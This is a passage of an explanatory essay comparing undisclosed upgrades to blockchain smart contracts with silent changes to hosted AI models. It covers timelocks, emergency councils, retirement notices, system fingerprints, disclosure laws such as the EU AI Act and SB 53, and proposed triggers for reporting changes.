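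When the researchers replayed the hacks in a model, a 48-hour delay combined with an emergency stop cancelled the attacker's change in six of them. Many of the other attackers exploited a bug or forged a message, so they didn't need the owner's key. The researchers also assumed that somebody would notice the queued change and use the stop in time.

### Enough time to leave

Delaying a contract change protects depositors only if they can withdraw before the delay ends. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes UPCX, where users had to wait 72 hours to withdraw and governance proposals took seven days, but administrators could act immediately. An attacker gained control of the one wallet that could upgrade all the core contracts. Even a 48-hour timelock on upgrades would have ended a day before a withdrawal requested when the timelock began went through.

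Leaving can take even longer on a layer-2 network, which holds users' money in an Ethereum contract but processes transactions elsewhere and records the results on Ethereum. On one common type, the optimistic rollup, outsiders have about a week to challenge a result before it becomes final, which slows withdrawals. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) argues that a timelock alone is not enough, and discusses a rule that upgrades must take effect later than forced withdrawals, which the operator can't refuse. DeFiScan, a scheme for rating contracts, sets a minimum of 7 days for users to leave, and 30 days for its strictest level.

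A pause can also reduce the time users have to withdraw before an upgrade. L2BEAT, a site that assesses layer-2 networks, says in its *Stage 1 requirements update* that any upgrade delay should account for how long a pause can last. If a small group can stop withdrawals for three days, a seven-day delay may leave users only four days to withdraw.

Operators of most layer-2 networks can upgrade them instantly, leaving users no time to exit. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) found this in 111 of 129 projects (86%), using L2BEAT's data from July 2025. In 65 of the projects, withdrawals would freeze if the approved operators stopped working. These figures count every project equally, so they don't show what share of users' money is exposed.

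Ishmaev and colleagues also collected 32 incidents from 2022 to 2025, of which 19 were outages or slowdowns in the systems that order transactions. Few reflected the risk of instant upgrades, but they still give that risk high priority because one malicious upgrade could trap or take everyone's money. The risk extends to contracts that nobody can upgrade. Salehi and colleagues point out that if a layer-2 network's main contract on Ethereum is upgradeable, the network's operators can in effect change the rules for every contract on it.

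### Who can skip the delay

Salehi and colleagues found that one private key was enough to upgrade about half of the proxies they studied, though their data are from 2020 and 2021 and the share may have changed. A multi-signature wallet may also be less safe than it looks, because one person can hold several of its keys.

At the lending service Bent Finance, a single key was enough to upgrade the contract. Someone used it to install code that moved about $12 million in tokens to their own account, then installed a clean version to hide the theft from anyone who later checked only the current code.

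Some projects that normally delay upgrades also let a small committee, usually called a security council, upgrade the code immediately in an emergency. ZKsync, a layer-2 network, allows this if its Security Council, its Guardians (a second body) and the ZKsync Foundation all approve. The ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) lists five such upgrades between January and mid-August. All five fixed flaws that nobody was known to have exploited, and the council avoided the usual public vote because a vote would have revealed the flaws.

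These bypasses may become more common. ZKsync Security Council's *[GAP-5] Update Emergency Upgrade Terminology and Classification* (2026) explains that AI tools are helping developers find flaws sooner, so emergency upgrades are increasingly preventive. The proposal renamed them "instant upgrades" and introduced separate labels for preventive patches and responses to attacks. Users can tell from the label whether an attack is under way, but they still get no time to leave before the upgrade takes effect.

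Councils also differ in what they publish afterwards. ZKsync's council gave a line or so on each flaw and decided that fuller reports would create further risk. Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23* (2026) explains exactly which check was missing from the code of Scroll, another layer-2 network.

Emergency action can take days. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes a flaw in a timelock contract. The foundation alerted its council early on 22 May, and the council completed the repair about 66 hours later, longer than DeFiner's ordinary delay. The foundation said that no funds were at risk, so the council may have seen no need to hurry.

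Ahmadvand and colleagues treat any role that can bypass a timelock as a path with no delay. That seems right for a single key, but harsh for an arrangement like ZKsync's, where three bodies must agree. A project can also limit what its emergency group may do. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) compared responses to 705 exploits and found that narrow measures, such as freezing one account or one function, contained attacks about as well as broad ones and were typically slightly faster. This doesn't prove that narrow measures would have worked in every case, since the worst attacks may have needed broad ones.

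Still, Dana's vault could let a small group stop withdrawals immediately while requiring every code change to go through the timelock. She might lose access to her money for a few days, but she would get notice before the vault's rules changed.

### Retirement dates for models

For hosted models, the closest equivalent to a timelock is a retirement notice, which gives the date a snapshot will stop working. Anthropic has promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The old model keeps running during the notice period, so customers can compare it with a replacement.

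Sixty days would probably be enough for the insurer. To detect a four-point fall in accuracy, it would need to grade 720 summaries from each version, which takes about 120 hours. Two people working 30 hours a week would finish in two weeks, leaving more than six weeks to rewrite instructions or find another model. A team that relies on a dozen snapshots would have a harder time.

Notice periods also depend on the kind of model. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard lists notice periods for preview models separately from those for generally available ones. They found that providers had given less notice for some specialised or experimental models than their general guarantees require. They propose measuring how many versions were retired without any notice, but have not yet done so.

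Customers can sometimes keep using a retired model by moving to another provider. Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 from its own API on 15 September 2025, but Amazon's Bedrock kept serving it for another 338 days, until 19 August 2026. Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice that reconciled the two dates, so a customer who read only Cohere's notice might not have known that the model was still available on Bedrock.

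A retirement notice covers only the end of a snapshot. Suppose harbor-2's provider promises in January to keep a snapshot until June, then makes its filter stricter in March. The provider has kept its promise, but the insurer may start getting refusals for its letters. A retirement policy also doesn't require notice when an alias moves to a new model. Customers can often avoid that change by requesting a snapshot, but a new filter usually replaces the old one for everybody. Advance notice of a filter change would therefore let the insurer prepare, but not keep the old filter.

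### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI models deal mainly with documentation and severe risks, and give ordinary customers little advance warning of changes.

| Rule | What triggers a duty after a change | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The required documentation is out of date | Regulators on request, and businesses that build the model into their own systems |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The change materially undermines the case that the model's severe risks are acceptable | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
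| California's SB 53 | The developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one | The public |

The European Union's AI Act began to apply duties to providers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to regulators on request. They must also keep separate information up to date for businesses that build on the model, which could include the insurer. For models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, the Act also requires evaluations and reports of serious incidents.

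The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Under its transparency chapter, providers should update a model's documentation when relevant details change and keep the earlier versions for ten years. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A provider that deliberately makes a change serious enough to require a new risk report must finish the report and the assessment behind it before releasing the change. This rule is the most similar to a timelock, but the report goes to the AI Office, and providers don't have to give customers time to react.

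Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and doesn't address many changes to a deployed service. Adding a new system prompt or filter, for example, involves no further training of the model.

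California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. Large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so developers have to judge whether an update qualifies. If they publish the report on the day of release, customers have no time to prepare.

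As of early December 2026, New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act largely follows California's law.

### Three triggers applied to one change

Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers would replace words such as "material" and "substantial" with measurements and a list of components. Suppose harbor-2's provider makes its filter stricter about medication on 10 June. About 300 of the insurer's 2,000 daily letters mention medication, and the filter goes from blocking 3 of them a day to blocking 12.

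Suppose a provider runs a fixed set of harmful requests before and after changing a model, and refusals rise from 96% to 97%. If the capability trigger is set at five percentage points, the change doesn't require a full re-evaluation.

A provider might test for drift by sending 10,000 fixed prompts, 200 of them about medication. If the share of medication prompts that are blocked rises from 1% to 4%, that adds only six refusals, or 0.06% of the whole set. Almost any plausible threshold for a drift trigger would be too high to detect this.

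Under a **component trigger**, the provider must log the change within a fixed time, whatever its effect, because a filter is on the list of components. If the limit is seven days, the insurer might not read "safety filter updated, 10 June" until 17 June. By then the filter would have blocked about 63 more letters than usual, but the insurer would know where to look for the cause.

None of the laws in the table would clearly have required anyone to tell the insurer even this much. Abraham and Bucknall note that current legal duties apply mainly to the model, while people use a larger system built around it. The component trigger fills that gap by requiring a log entry, but it doesn't require advance warning. Requiring the entry a week before any planned change, except for urgent security fixes like ZKsync's, would help customers more.

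Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, so that providers find it harder to tune their models to the prompts. They accept that this would only reduce the problem. A provider could also divide one large change into several small ones. If the threshold for refusals is five points, four updates of two points each would all stay below it but add up to eight. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version, instead of with the previous update, would prevent this.

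The burden of reporting is a weaker objection to the component trigger than to the other triggers, because a log entry takes minutes and a provider needs some internal record of its changes anyway. Full re-evaluations can be expensive and slow, and a low threshold might discourage a provider from releasing an improvement, including a safer filter. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting and re-evaluating changes. Those industries change their products far less often than some AI companies do, so the comparison supports having such rules more than it supports any particular threshold.

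If only the provider measures a change, outsiders have to trust its report that the change stayed below the threshold. Abraham and Bucknall therefore pair the triggers with their proposed safe harbour for good-faith testing, and cite similar protections in copyright law, financial regulation and the treatment of whistleblowers. Extending the safe harbour to commercial customers such as the insurer would let the people most affected by a change check whether it was as small as the provider reported.

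## Does the contract record predict what happens with models?

Nobody has counted unannounced changes to hosted models the way Wang and colleagues counted contract upgrades, so it is tempting to borrow their result. The argument would go like this:

1. The ledger publicly records every contract upgrade.
2. The main explorers still failed to show most upgraded contracts as upgraded.
3. Companies that serve AI models have much the same reasons to keep quiet about changes as contract developers do.
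4. Those companies keep no public record of changes that outsiders can check.
5. So the public misses changes to served models at least as often as it misses contract upgrades.

If people overlook changes to contracts that are recorded on a public ledger, it seems they should overlook even more changes to models, since no ledger records those.

Wang and colleagues write only about contracts, and Abraham and Bucknall only about AI services, so neither paper makes this argument. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) come closer in *EigenAI*, where they contrast blockchains, on which anyone can verify a change, with AI systems, which "remain opaque". They have a commercial interest in this contrast because their company's platform publishes an encrypted, signed receipt for every answer a model gives. They don't use contracts to estimate how many model changes go unseen, and someone who read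 only their account would expect contract users to be well informed.

### Testing the premises

The ledger records every upgrade, including those that Wang and colleagues' method could not find. The explorers missed 77% of upgraded contracts, counting every cloned wallet separately. The share could be as low as a third if one counts upgrade chains instead.

The explorers missed upgrades mostly because they failed to detect changes already on the ledger, whatever the developers had announced elsewhere. If developers had announced half of the missed upgrades on their own websites, someone who checked both the explorer and the websites would have missed about 39% instead of 77%. Since developers' silence didn't cause most of the explorers' failures, showing that AI companies also prefer not to disclose changes does not extend the finding to models.

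The two groups share some reasons for silence, such as protecting a security fix or avoiding the work of explaining small changes. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) offer a more respectable reason in *Update Opacity*, arguing that disclosing every update to an AI system would overload its users. They propose telling users only about changes that pass a threshold. Abraham and Bucknall report that disclosure after release was one of AI developers' weakest areas in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades them on openness.

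Contracts come from thousands of developers, many of them anonymous, and some intend to steal. Wang and colleagues list Meerkat Finance, which lost about $32 million after a malicious upgrade, as a "rug pull", meaning that insiders took the users' money. By contrast, a few large companies serve most of the leading closed models under their own names. They have reputations to lose, and their business customers can complain and leave. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught faking stable answers to hide an update would damage a provider more than the undisclosed update itself.

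Customers leave less readily than this objection assumes. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code on GitHub for software that had moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Of the code changes that named a replacement, only 8% switched to another company, and a further 16% added a second company alongside the first. Developers were no more likely to switch when the retirement had broken their software. These retirements were announced, and developers might react more angrily to a hidden change. Even so, the fear of losing customers is probably a weaker check on large providers than it first appears.

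AI companies keep no public record that outsiders can check. Most keep a changelog, but the company decides what goes into it. The lack of a public record may make some providers more careful about their announcements, because customers have nowhere else to look. A contract developer, by contrast, can say that the upgrade is visible on the blockchain. There is little evidence on this either way, but the argument depends on the assumption that removing the public record changes nothing else.

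### Whether any percentage carries over

"At least as often" could refer to the share of changes that people miss or to the number. Suppose that in one year harbor-2's provider makes one unannounced change, while the administrator of Dana's vault makes ten upgrades, seven of which her explorer doesn't show. The public has missed 100% of the model's changes and 70% of the vault's, but Dana has been exposed to seven unseen changes and the insurer to only one.

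Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring OpenAI's API, which is evidence against expecting the same rate of hidden changes at every company. If each endpoint had changed 0.43 times a year, the chance of detecting no changes would have been about 5%, so a higher rate is unlikely, at least for changes large enough for the study to detect. The average across all ten companies was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The OpenAI result doesn't show what share of the company's changes went unannounced, because the researchers had no detected changes to check.

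Azure's endpoints were less stable, although Azure also serves OpenAI's models. The researchers flagged two changes there in only 1.6 endpoint-years, one of them on gpt-4o. If the endpoints of both companies changed at the same rate, the chance that both changes would happen on Azure is

(1.6 / 8.5)² ≈ 3.5%

where 8.5 is the total number of endpoint-years for the two companies. A comparison picked out after seeing the results deserves some suspicion, but it suggests that stability depends on the company running the model as well as on the model. If a rate doesn't carry over from OpenAI to Azure, it is unlikely to carry over from blockchains to both.

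The share of model changes that go unannounced is even less certain. Only one of the eight changes found with border inputs is known to have a public notice, so the undisclosed share in that study could be anywhere from 0% to 88%. The 77% falls within that range, but the range is too wide to support it.

Model changes also lack a natural unit. A contract upgrade replaces one code address with another, so two people who count upgrades from the ledger by the same rules should get the same total. If harbor-2's provider edits the system prompt, tightens a filter and moves some traffic to new chips on the same afternoon, one person might count three changes and another one. Without an agreed unit, neither the 77% nor any recount of it can be used as an estimate for models.

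### Five predictions that could fail

The contract record might still show where changes tend to go undisclosed, even if it can't show how many do. It suggests five patterns that should also appear in AI services if the comparison is sound.

| Prediction | It would fail if |
|---|---|
| The gap is widest where a deployment departs from the form that tools track | Companies documented unusual changes as reliably as launches |
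| A label supplied by the operator can mislead | The label changed exactly when the service changed |
| One change reaches many dependants at once | Customers' fixes were spread evenly over time |
| Dependants break when an interface changes | Customers' software kept working after the change |
| A public record informs few people unless someone indexes it | Open models with public file histories had informative version names |

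All the results used to test these predictions were already public, so none is strictly a forecast. Some of the outcomes were also easy to guess without knowing anything about contracts.

Contracts themselves only partly support the idea that the gap is widest for unusual deployments, since BscScan also missed many standard ones.

For models, the standard form of change is probably the launch of a new version under a new name. In the scorecard, companies document launches better than changes to existing models. This matches the prediction, but a company whose existing models rarely change would have little to document.

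A stronger test would detect changes independently, sort them by whether the API returned a new model name, and search for a dated notice of each. Suppose companies announced 80% of the changes that came with a new name and 50% of the others. A researcher would need about 36 changes of each kind to detect the difference reliably, by the formula used earlier for harbor-2's summaries. At the average rate in the logprob study, collecting 72 changes would take about 84 endpoint-years, roughly twice as many as that study covered.

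A misleading label was easy to predict, since the name deepseek-chat had already covered ten releases. The system fingerprint, OpenAI's code for the configuration behind an answer, is a less obvious case. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated snapshots, over two months and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, and no value accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any name. Two answers picked at random under the same name would therefore have different fingerprints at least 81% of the time.

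OpenAI advised developers to treat a new fingerprint as a sign that the underlying system had changed. An insurer that followed this advice would get almost constant alarms. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 fingerprints in those two months of 2026, although Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in its answers over about six months of 2025. The periods don't overlap, but most of the new fingerprints probably reflect different machines or software settings with little effect on the answers.

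The fingerprints did help identify the snapshot behind an alias. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots in the study. A customer who kept a list of each snapshot's fingerprints could have noticed if the alias moved from one snapshot to another. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field, and its newer Responses API doesn't return it.

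An operator's label can mislead in both fields, but in different ways. SolidlyProxy's Etherscan page would stay the same even if its real code changed, while OpenAI's fingerprint often changes when customers would probably notice no difference.

### Shared changes and broken software

An attacker who compromised a governance contract at the project Wilder World made malicious upgrades to eight contracts. Model retirements can affect far more software at once. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku, Kim found about 25 times as many fixes as in an average week of the previous two months. The same happened with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic gave about 60 days' notice of all three retirements.

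The increase was much smaller in two other cases. Fixes roughly doubled after OpenAI closed its Assistants API with a year's notice, and rose by only 30% after Google's postponed shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The size of the increase therefore seems to depend on how a company handles the change, though a single shared service can clearly affect many customers at once. This is a weak test of the contract record, because nobody needed the record to predict that shared effect. The test is also weak because Kim studied announced retirements, which can stop software completely, whereas a silent update usually leaves it running.

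Kim estimates that developers made 82% of their changes away from retired models after the shutdown date. In a hand-checked sample, 40% of the genuine changes made after a shutdown were repairs to live software, while 45% looked planned and mentioned no failure. Some developers found that changing the model's name wasn't enough, because the replacement rejected a setting that the old model had accepted, such as the limit on answer length. Contract upgrades that change a function's inputs cause the same kind of failure.

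A caller can normally see when a call to a contract has failed, but software built on a model may hide the failure. About 8% of the genuine changes in Kim's sample mentioned failures of this kind. In one case, a tool for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" for every request because of its error handling.

A model's interface is also harder to define. Willison, in *hyrums law*, quotes a saying among programmers that, with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". For example, the insurer's software depends on the usual length of harbor-2's summaries, which is not guaranteed in any documentation. Programmers knew this about software long before they used hosted language models, so broken dependants are the weakest test of the five.

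### A public record that few people can use

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, provides a fairer test of whether a public record is enough, because outsiders can examine the history of changes to a model's files. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language-model repositories. They found almost 1.3 million file changes, of which about 41% affected the files that contain the weights. Only 3,471 of the repositories (6.6%) had a version in their name. (The paper's abstract presents the 41% as the share of weight changes that went undocumented, but the results show that it is the weight files' share of all changes.)

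Someone who relied on names would therefore learn almost nothing about most of these changes. Even version numbers were not very informative. The researchers found no significant difference between the kinds of changes in major versions, such as v2, and those in minor ones, such as v1.1.

This moderately supports the prediction. Some of the file changes may have been first uploads or saved stages of training, and many developers put each new version in a separate repository. The researchers also didn't ask users what they knew. Still, the names could have been informative, so the prediction had a real chance of failing.

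Two proposals would create public records for hosted models. Alves and colleagues would publish a receipt for every answer, with a model identifier and the type of chip used. Song would have providers publish an identifier tied to the weights and hidden prompts. Either could give the insurer's auditor something to check. But UpgradeHub lacked most upgrade histories even though the ledger contained them, so someone would also have to turn the new records into a page where the insurer could look up harbor-2.

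### Where the likeness ends

Dana's auditor can compare code exactly, while the insurer has only sampled answers to compare. Changes to a model can also be harder to explain. The auditor can point to the line of public source code that introduced a new fee, but even someone who has the weights of both model versions may be unable to explain why the new one leaves out an exclusion clause.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this "update opacity". It occurs when experts who inspect a model can't explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. Publishing every change to harbor-2's weights would therefore help the insurer less than publishing source code helps Dana. The difference is smaller for prompt edits, which people can read, and for the many contracts whose source code is missing.

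A provider can also change a model for only some of its customers. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the same model name can lead to different configurations depending on the customer's region, account type or place in a trial. By contrast, all calls to Dana's vault at a given moment run the same code. That code may treat callers differently, but her auditor can find the rule on the ledger.

Theft makes up much more of the record for contracts than for models. In one case that Wang and colleagues collected, the lending service Radiant required several people to approve an upgrade, but an attacker compromised several keys and took about $58 million. The closest cases for models are probably the changes to Grok's system prompt that xAI blamed on employees. Someone who gains control of a model could spread propaganda or steal data from customers, but usually can't withdraw customers' money.

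Dana could therefore lose all her savings in one transaction, whereas the insurer is more likely to suffer from a growing number of bad summaries. That gives the insurer more time to notice and switch to another model, though a single summary that omits an exclusion clause could still lead it to pay a claim wrongly. The difference would shrink if models controlled money directly. Alves and colleagues expect AI agents to trade, manage funds and decide insurance claims, and a hidden change to one of those agents could cost someone money immediately.

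### Software libraries and ordinary web services

Programmers might find it more natural to compare a hosted model with a software library, a package of code that other programs use. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) write in *Test Before You Deploy* that library changes usually come with version numbers, and that developers test them before deciding whether to adopt them. If the insurer used a library to format dates, it could keep version 1.4.2 for years while others upgraded.

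*LLM Code Smells* (2026) applies the same habit to models. It classes a request to an alias as a fault in the customer's own code, and recommends requesting a fixed snapshot and recording its name. This is sensible advice, but a snapshot gives the insurer less control than a copy of a library would because, as Kim points out, a customer can't keep a retired model. When a small library called left-pad vanished from a public registry in 2016, thousands of other projects stopped building, but anyone with a copy could go on using it. The library comparison therefore works best for open models that customers run on their own machines.

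Ristea and Mavroudis describe three kinds of reference in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of code. Each closely resembles a kind of model name. A branch is designed to move to newer code, as an alias moves to newer models. A tag should stay fixed, but its owner can move it. Similarly, a snapshot stays fixed only if the provider keeps its promise not to change it. A commit hash depends on the content itself, as Replicate's deployment hashes do.

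A closed model is more like an ordinary web service than a library. Suppose the insurer uses an online service to check postal addresses. The operator can change it overnight, and the insurer has no copy of the old version. Chishti and colleagues note that such services typically have version numbers and formal agreements about the level of service. They argue that models differ because the provider doesn't specify how the model should behave. An address check usually has one right answer, but a letter can have many acceptable summaries.

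They propose that customers write the specification themselves. The insurer might require every summary to mention all exclusions and stay under 120 words, then test each new model against those rules before using it. The researchers tried this on several Claude models with 25 programming prompts and found differences that an average score could hide. Results varied more between models on tasks that required structured data than on tasks such as writing login code, and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrapped its output in extra information.

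They also report that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggest that the service had silently changed. This is weak evidence because they ran each prompt only three to five times, through a web interface, and ordinary variation could easily explain one failure. Testing also has a practical limit. The insurer can refuse to adopt a new snapshot that fails its tests, but if the provider applies a new filter to the old snapshot, the tests can only detect the change after it has taken effect.

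The web-service comparison explains more about the insurer's position than the contract comparison does, especially the provider's control and the risk of broken software. Contracts are more useful for judging what a public record of model changes would achieve. Most web services have never had a complete public history of their changes, so they offer little evidence about whether people would find and use one.
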